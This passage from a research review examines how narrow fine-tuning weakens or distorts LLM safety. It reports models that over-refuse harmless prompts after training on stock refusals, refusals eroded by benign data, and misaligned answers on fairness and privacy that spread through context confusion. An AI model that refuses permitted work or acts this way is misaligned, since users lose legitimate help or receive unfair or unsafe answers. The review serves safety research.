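Specialized models that other developers have published vary more. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave five of these models 100 plainly harmful requests. Medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 7B Chat refused them all. A medical version of Gemma 2 9B failed to refuse 1% of them, and a financial version failed to refuse 21%. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health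 Attendant Control* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical was safer than the model it was fine-tuned from, while the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

Language models used as judges can also misclassify the answers of fine-tuned models. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on several tasks, including science questions with one-letter answers and reading questions with yes-or-no answers. Some of the models then answered harmful questions in the same format. Llama Guard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. For Qwen3-8B, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on the one-letter answers, but the higher figure largely reflects a loss of coherence.

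The one-letter replies are a clear case of a new default form, since the model neither refuses nor helps. Cao and colleagues wouldn't count such a reply as compliance, so their method doesn't mistake it for a loss of safety, but they would also count a model that had replaced its refusals with single letters as having kept them. Measured safety also depends on the test questions. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than before on one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' sets of harmful questions and less safe on another.

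### Reading harmfulness inside the model

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) reports that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along different directions in their hidden states. Harmfulness is easiest to read at the last token of the request, and the inclination to refuse at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins.

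Cao and colleagues measured both positions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers. A probe multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(h) = w^\top h + b$$

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each layer and position of the original model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They chose each probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ so that harmful requests would score higher. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models, using requests not used in the fitting.

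The test depends on keeping the probe frozen, because a frozen probe works only if the fine-tuned model still represents harmfulness as the original model did. A probe refitted on each fine-tuned model could find the information even if training had moved it.

To measure the quality of the separation, they used

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average scores of the two groups and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores within them. A probe's retention is its $d'$ in the fine-tuned model divided by its $d'$ in the original. Suppose the averages start 10 apart with a spread of 1, so $d'$ is 10. If training shrinks the gap to 5.3 and widens the spread to 1.3, $d'$ falls to about 4.1 and retention is 0.41.

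| Measure | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Lowest AUROC in any fine-tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests below the original threshold, where refusal weakened | At most 3% | 39% (median) |

AUROC here measures how reliably harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. At the request's last token, the original distinction between harmful and harmless requests survived in every model, including a version of Ministral that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The hidden states at that token moved, typically by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages in the models with weakened refusals, but the two groups did not get closer together.

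Harmful requests moved toward the harmless side at the template's last token, while harmless requests stayed where they were. On a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 in the original Llama. The score was 1.01 after GSM8K training, and the model still refused, but it fell to 0.52 after Alpaca training, and the model began to answer.

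Harmful compliance rose more in models that drifted further. Across all 138 fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between retention at the template's last token and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87. Within single models it ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. The same pattern appeared across requests to the same model. In models with weakened refusals, the harmful requests they answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests still had a median score of 0.95.

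The change also comes early. Cao and colleagues checked one run of each model and dataset at several points in LoRA training. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention at the template's last token fell to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 updates, close to its final value of 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Similarly, models learned the form of answers early in Wang and colleagues' experiments with shuffled labels.

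Any fine-tuning will change the activations at the template's last token to some extent, because the model computes the first word of its answer there. As a control, the team used a frozen probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm. At this token, the length probe retained 0.72 of its separation where refusal held and 0.58 where refusal weakened. The harmfulness probe retained more than 0.72 where refusal held and much less than 0.58 where it weakened, so general disruption can't explain the result.

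A probe refitted on each fine-tuned model retained 0.67 at the template's last token where refusal had weakened. Part of the apparent loss is therefore a rearrangement that affects only the frozen probe, and part is a real reduction in separation.

The probes scored nearly perfectly at the request partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and a probe can learn to recognize the collection. The results held for pairs of requests with equal word counts, but on requests from new collections the probes were weaker even in the original models. On these new requests, median retention where refusal had weakened was 0.84 at the request and 0.46 at the template. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests was still better preserved at the request than at the template, but less completely than the main figures suggest.

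### What a surviving signal leaves open

A probe can show that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. The distinction matters here because the harmfulness signal at the request doesn't come from refusal training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions and found that probes could already read harmfulness in the base models. Assistant training didn't systematically make it easier to read.

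Assistant training did change the link to the answer. Weng and colleagues measured how much each layer's output raised the scores of words that begin refusals, relative to words that begin compliant answers, and compared this effect on harmful and harmless requests. In the feed-forward layers, assistant training increased the extra push toward refusal on harmful requests in all 18 pairs. The median share of the positive push that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

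So a model that had completely lost its refusal training should still pass the frozen-probe test at the request, just as a base model would. Passing the test rules out one kind of erasure, in which the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. It doesn't show whether the weights still contain the learned connection between that distinction and a refusal.

The probe at the template's last token evidently measures something close to the inclination to refuse. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests that merely look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. Its decline is therefore partly a second measurement of the behavior itself, so the correlation of −0.87 doesn't identify a cause, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. A developer could still use the probe to rank different fine-tuned versions of a model without generating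 any answers, but it doesn't work as an absolute scale, because some Gemma models lost half of their separation while hardly becoming more compliant.

### The safety-routing account

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training mainly teaches a model to connect its existing representations of harm to refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this connection near the output. Their first evidence is the geometry of the weights.

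For each block of weights, they compute the matrix

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing harmful request $i$. A small weight change $\delta$ changes that log-probability by about $g_i^\top \delta$, so $\delta^\top F \delta$ is the average squared change over all the requests. The largest eigenvalue of $F$, called the sharpness, is the greatest such effect that a change of length 1 can have.

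In the starting chat model, this sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. For refusals, the largest direction accounted for 49% of the total over the top 64, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Extra training on refusals reduced the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it in the last layer. In one feed-forward matrix there, sharpness rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals but only 1.2 for science questions. Because sharpness measures squared changes, the worst step of a given size in that matrix would change the log-probability of a refusal about $\sqrt{11.2} \approx 3.3$ times as much as before.

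Guo and colleagues take this increase in sharpness as the reason refusals are fragile, but it could equally be a result of losing them. The gradient contains the token force, which grows as the target becomes less likely. If there are only two possible tokens, a refusal with a probability of 0.9 has a force of (0.1, −0.1), whose squared length is 0.02. At a probability of 0.5, the squared length is 0.5, or 25 times as large. Anything that makes refusals less likely will therefore tend to raise the measured sharpness. Where the sharpness changed is more informative than how much it changed, because it continued to fall in the middle layers.

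The team also replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state just before the answer with the refusing model's, one layer at a time. Doing this at the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words over compliance words. A high figure is expected there because next-token probabilities depend only on the last layer's state and the output weights, so almost any difference between the models would carry over. The smaller effects of replacements in earlier layers are more informative. However, Cao and colleagues saw models with weakened refusals diverge from the others at between 30% and 69% of the network's depth, so the disruption doesn't seem to be confined to the end.

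Word scores at intermediate layers are better evidence that the refusal route survives. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher. The tendency to refuse was still active, but a stronger tendency to comply outweighed it.

Starting the answer with a fixed apology such as "I'm sorry" also restored many refusals. It reduced unsafe answers from 60% to 2% in a Llama model that had received 10,000 extra refusal examples before the harmless fine-tuning, and from 86% to 35% in a model that had received 256. Refusals returned fully after training on as few as ten safety examples. The apology adds no knowledge about safety, but even a base model would probably tend to continue it with a refusal. Without a base model for comparison, neither kind of recovery shows how much of the original safety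 training survived.

Chhabra and colleagues provide stronger evidence from the published models. They found the direction in the original model's hidden states that separates harmful from harmless requests and leads to refusal, then made a small edit to the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen that direction. Before the edit, the financial Gemma model failed to refuse 21% of plainly harmful requests. Afterward, with no further training, it refused all of them and only slightly more ordinary requests. The fine-tuned model's later layers must therefore still have been able to turn the strengthened signal into a refusal. The edit can't show that the whole mechanism was intact, because the signal came from the original model.

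### Refusals and general ability

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of refusals as severe and the loss of other abilities as mild. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on Alpaca examples, support this for LoRA but less clearly for full fine-tuning.

| Training | Unsafe answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 |
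| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 |

After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the model scored little better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing. The learning rate was well above the range that Lin and colleagues associate with severe forgetting, so the training settings probably caused much of the damage. With LoRA, the model kept almost all of its refusals after training on 100 examples but not after 5,000, even though its MMLU score fell by only about three points. Gentler training evidently delays the loss of refusals but doesn't reliably prevent it.

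### Why style matters more than topic

Fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca, a programming dataset, weakened refusals in most models, while fine-tuning on medical exam questions never did in Cao and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't weaken refusals by changing what the model knows about harm, since programming data has little to do with harm.

Ren and colleagues' equation suggests why. An update lowers another answer's probability most when the two contexts are similar and the answers compete at the same point. Many of the harmful test requests and many instruction-style prompts are short commands to explain, list or write something. The training answers begin immediately with the requested material, so their openings compete with the opening of a refusal. A word problem or a multiple-choice question is much less like a harmful request, so training on its answer should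 interfere less with refusals. This is an inference from the equation, as Cao and colleagues didn't measure how individual updates affected refusals.

The same reasoning predicts that ordinary examples can together weaken refusals, without any unusual ones among them. Guo and colleagues found this when they trained on sets of 100 general examples whose updates conflicted least with safety. The share of unsafe answers still reached 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Strong conflicts can make refusals weaken more, but they aren't necessary.

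*When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) tested the role of style more directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 instructions that called for lists or poems. The researchers also included 50 safety examples, which they rewrote in different styles. Only safety examples in the same style as the rest of the data fully preserved the model's safety, and the difference was especially large for poems. Like letter answers under a particular pair of labels, refusals seem to depend partly on the form of the exchanges the model was trained on.

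*DataShield* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general rather than less able to perceive harm, which could also explain the pattern. Unlike emergent misalignment, this change would not need flawed training data. For short commands, general compliance and a default of starting with the requested material predict the same behavior. The two explanations should differ on harmful requests whose form is unlike the training data, which a more compliant model would still answer. When Cao and colleagues trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on instruction-style data, it almost stopped reasoning before its answers. This side observation favors the default, since greater compliance doesn't readily explain it.

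Style doesn't account for everything. Training on GSM8K weakened OLMo 2's refusals in all three runs and reduced retention at the template's last token to between 0.20 and 0.23, the lowest of any LoRA training. It also reduced the length probe's retention at the request to 0.75, while other models showed little change. The training therefore seems to have disturbed OLMo 2 more widely, for reasons that remain unclear. In Paramkusham's experiments, training on medical exam questions and research questions raised the share of requests Gemma didn't refuse by 10.3 points, while a financial set that included general instruction data raised it by only 2.8.

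## When the small narrow set is itself safety training

Developers also use small training sets to add refusals, correct faults or teach preferred behaviors. These sets are often as narrow as the factual and programming sets, with a few hundred or a few thousand examples whose answers share an opening, a length or a tone, so we should expect similar side effects. Researchers have measured several.

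### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, typically because it resembles a harmful one, as when a question about killing weeds is mistaken for one about killing people. In an early experiment, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) trained base models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make answers to harmful requests much safer, but with 2,000, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts.

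Standard benchmarks didn't detect this. Scores on three tests of reading, science and common sense changed by at most about 0.3 points, and ratings of open-ended answers didn't fall.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) repeated the experiment with newer base models and varied the wording of the refusals. Some training answers contained only a stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", others only the reason for refusing, and others the stock statement followed by the reason. The table shows the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that each model answered after training on 256 and on 2,048 safety examples.

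| Model | Stock refusal only | Stock refusal, then reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 → 16 | 39 → 35 | 71 → 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 56 → 41 | 49 → 43 | 75 → 68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 → 40 | 44 → 42 | 68 → 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 → 20 | 37 → 34 | 65 → 54 |

The extra examples improved safety very little. Models trained on 256 stock refusals complied with only 1% to 5% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and those trained on 2,048 complied with 0% to 1%. The judge counted an answer to a harmless prompt as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer, so the table overstates how often the models refused these prompts outright.

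A model can refuse most harmful requests without refusing this many harmless ones. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the same harmless prompts and complied with 7% of the AdvBench requests. Its post-training was far more extensive than a few hundred added refusals.

### Why a stock refusal spreads

When Kim and Kim cut each reason to one sentence, Llama still answered 74% of the harmless prompts, so the shortness of stock refusals doesn't explain the difference. The position of the refusal mattered more, since moving the stock statement from the beginning of the training answers to the end raised Llama's rate from 39% to 60%.

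In the most telling test, Kim and Kim used no refusal and instead put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason. Llama's rate still fell from 71% to 44%, probably because a model learns a fixed opening very easily and, after producing it, continues with the text that followed it in training. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one gave a rate of 55%, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

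Kim and Kim also added the stock statement only to training answers whose prompts contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256. They then tested 50 harmless prompts for each word. Adding the statement for "shoot" lowered the model's rate on "shoot" prompts from 88% to 72%, and adding it for "steal" lowered the rate on "steal" prompts from 64% to 52%. For "kill" the drop was only three prompts out of 50. Training on one word also affected prompts with another. The rate on "money" prompts fell from 60% to 42% in all four models trained with a different word.

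The equation for how one training example affects another prompt predicts that refusals will spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies it to safety training and finds that harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes remain similar inside the model throughout training, so an update that makes refusal more likely on one also makes it more likely on the other. In the paper's experiments, over-refusal appeared early in training and eventually exceeded 20% on the lookalikes. Harmless instruction data can likewise weaken refusals, because training the model to comply with harmless prompts also makes it more likely to comply with similar harmful ones.

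### Losses in reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on each of two safety sets, using 1,000 examples and five passes each time. One set, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful question with the same short thought and an immediate refusal. The other, drawn from the SafeChain collection, contained long reasoning. The researchers measured reasoning ability by averaging scores on tests of competition mathematics, general mathematics and graduate-level science.

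| Model | Reasoning (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. This fits the view that a model adopts the form of its training answers as its new default, since every example taught the model to stop thinking almost at once. The learning rate probably contributed too, because it was 50 times the one Lin and colleagues recommend.

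The longer examples did less damage but also improved safety less reliably. After SafeChain training, another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points on the science test, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source of the safety text caused the loss in reasoning. Before training, they had the smaller s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and answers of each safety set in its own words. They kept the original text wherever the rewrite was too long or turned into commentary on the task. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

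| Safety set | Reasoning, original text (%) | Reasoning, rewritten (%) | Safety, original text (%) | Safety, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting also reduced the damage when Shi and colleagues taught models new facts, so it seems to help with very different material. The benefit was small for STAR-1, though, and no model in the table returned to its original reasoning score.

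Xie's team avoided the loss entirely in one further run, which trained a low-rank adapter on the rewritten DirectRefusal data at a fifth of the learning rate. Safety rose to 98.7%, and reasoning ended at 59.2%, slightly above where it began. The same settings with the original text left all three safety scores unchanged, as if the model had learned nothing. That result is odd enough that the experiment should be repeated, but the successful run suggests that safety training needn't reduce a model's reasoning ability.

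### What ten refusals bring back

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each set. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%. They conclude that the training activates safety knowledge the model already has, which matches the view that old behavior is hidden rather than erased.

However, the same ten examples caused severe over-refusal. Before the training, the model answered every harmless prompt that resembled a harmful one, but afterward it answered only 30% to 52% of them. The examples evidently restored the model's tendency to refuse without restoring much of its ability to tell when it should.

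This weakens an inference from earlier experiments, in which refusals returned after about ten safety examples. A rapid rise in refusals may show that the old safety training survived, but it may also be partly a new tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious. Also testing the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would help separate the two.

The model trained on the full R1-ACT set did better, answering 81% of the harmless prompts. The full set includes harmless requests, and the reasoning in each example labels the request as harmful or harmless before the answer begins. The ten-example sample happened to contain only harmful requests.

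### Good behavior in the wrong setting

A set of approved examples can also cause harm without teaching any refusals. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) note that the same advice can be right in one setting and wrong in another. Researchers should usually keep their data so that others can check their results, but a mobile app shouldn't keep its users' sensitive data by default. They call it context confusion when a model learns a behavior where it is appropriate and repeats it where it isn't.

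They used a language model to write three training sets of 1,000 questions and answers, each with 1,000 matching test questions:

| Training examples | Test questions |
|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding | Equal treatment of men and women |
| Keeping and sharing research data and open-source code | Handling users' private data |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | Physical safety of people |

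A second model removed the training answers it judged misaligned, generally less than 1%. The team then fine-tuned four chat models and had a judge score their answers to the test questions. Each cell shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training on the matching set.

| Model | Equal treatment | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
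| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

None of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the eight general questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. A developer who checked every training example and ran that standard test would have found nothing wrong.

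These rates describe hard cases. The team designed each test question to mirror a training example, often with similar words, and then made it more challenging. Rewording the questions lowered the rates, but they stayed well above those of the original models. In a more natural example, the team selected 391 questions from Dolly that call for choosing among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Training on these questions increased unfair answers to questions about which group of job applicants to avoid, and by more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

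### Why similar prompts move together

Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to similarity between the prompts. As in Palit and colleagues' account of lost facts, the same weight change produces similar shifts for prompts with similar hidden states. Here, the shift makes the model apply a habit learned from the training questions to the test questions.

The measurements fit this account. Before fine-tuning, the models' internal representations of a training question and a test question were almost as similar as those of two training questions, and fine-tuning shifted both kinds of question in similar directions. The team also added the average shift of the training questions to the representations of the test questions in the original model. This produced more misaligned answers than adding a random vector.

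In a further test, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the test questions' average hidden state from the training questions' hidden states during fine-tuning, which made the two sets less alike. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings. But the models also learned the training answers less well (final loss was 1.32, versus 0.94 in ordinary training), so weaker learning may account for part of the improvement.

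Context confusion differs from the general bad character that some researchers think causes emergent misalignment. The directions that separated misaligned from aligned answers were nearly perpendicular across the three subjects, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment found similarities above 0.8. The models appear to have learned three separate habits, each of which spread to related prompts.

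### Overriding trained conventions

Post-training also teaches conventions that are usually welcome, such as dividing advice into bullet points or correcting false statements. They become a problem if the model can't drop them when a user asks. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed group and three Chinese universities, tests for this with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The team listed common patterns in fine-tuning data and wrote eight types of instruction that reverse them. One asks for varied advice with no lists or paragraph breaks, another for code without comments, and a third for deliberately wrong answers. Language models grade the answers, and their grades matched those of human experts 98% of the time.

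The table shows English scores for some of the models from 2025 that the team tested.

| Model | All types (%) | Code without comments (%) | Unusual formatting (%) | Deliberately wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 54.2 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
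| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 72.0 | 30.3 | 0.0 |

When asked, most models can leave out comments, but some have much more difficulty using unusual formatting or giving wrong answers. Results from the two Qwen models suggest that reasoning before answering helps a model detect when an instruction conflicts with its usual behavior.

*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to conventions learned in fine-tuning, but its scores can't confirm this because the benchmark doesn't compare models before and after a particular training stage. Some failures may also be intended, since a developer who trains a model to be truthful may not want it to give wrong answers readily, even on request. The formatting results are easier to interpret because using bullet points when a user has asked for none has no safety benefit.

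### Making safety training spread as intended

The usual remedy is to mix a safety set with other data, as in replay, but whether this works depends on which data is added. Bakman and colleagues tried to prevent the privacy failures by adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to their 1,000 training examples, and separately by adding the safety data of Bianchi and colleagues, but neither reliably helped. Adding 50 good answers about users' private data brought the rate of privacy failures back to that of the original models.

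A small set of targeted examples can also reduce over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the phrases in harmful training prompts that come to trigger refusals, then builds harmless examples around them. Mixing 248 of these examples into the safety data gave a much better balance between safety and over-refusal than mixing in about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca.

The drawback is that a developer has to predict where the behavior might spread. For a set of refusals this is fairly easy, because the harmless prompts that the model might wrongly refuse share words with the harmful ones. It is harder to foresee that a set about breeding livestock will affect advice on hiring.

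Another approach is to train on reasons as well as examples. In an October 2026 update to its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. The closest measured evidence here comes from Kim and Kim. Their models answered more harmless prompts when the reasons in training named the specific danger in a request. Llama answered 80% of these prompts after training on specific reasons, compared with 66% for generic ones. But it was slightly less safe on a second set of harmful requests, complying with 5% after training on specific reasons and 2% after training on stock refusals followed by reasons. These models learned to give users short explanations, which is much narrower than learning a set of principles.

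Reinforcement learning is a third option, which trains a model on its own answers and tends to change it less. *SAVeR²* (2026) first fine-tunes a reasoning model to think about safety, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that pass several automatic checks. It counts any loss of reasoning ability relative to the original model against the method, a sensible standard for all safety training.

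Developers are also starting to automate the work of fixing single faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A method that scores well on one failure can still do damage elsewhere, as the 2,048 stock refusals did, so choosing which side effects to test for matters as much as the search for methods.

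### Testing after customization

Safety scores measured before customization don't carry over to the customized model. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 public adapters for the chat models Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They gave each adapted model 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories and compared its compliance with the original model's.

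On average, the adapted models became riskier in many categories, with relatively large increases for Qwen in misinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Both families became safer on copyright. In many categories the variation between adapters was larger than the average change, so a developer who knows the base model and the category still can't tell how one particular model changed. The collection includes many research adapters, some trained on insecure code or on refusals, so it isn't a sample of ordinary business use, but the variation is still hard to dismiss.

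A single overall score can hide these changes. If compliance rises by half a point on fraud and falls by half a point on copyright, the average doesn't change, even though the model has become more useful to fraudsters.

Asking a model what has changed can't yet replace testing it directly, though it would take less work. Yoshida and colleagues trained an extra adapter to make models report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. On new models and new categories, the reports were right 56% of the time for Qwen and 52% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48% and 51%. Without the extra adapter, the models did worse than random guessing.

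After customizing a model, a developer should therefore rerun the safety tests by category and add questions that resemble the new training data but call for different behavior. After training a model to fix a safety problem, the developer should check whether it still handles reasoning, format constraints, ordinary open-ended requests, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The last of these is the least studied. Bianchi's team, Kim and Kim, Huang's team and Xie's team all measured general abilities after safety training, but they mostly used questions with short or fixed answers, and none used IFEval. Scores on such questions can stay steady while format compliance collapses, as happened with Shi and colleagues' terse models, so these results don't rule out a similar loss after training on refusals.
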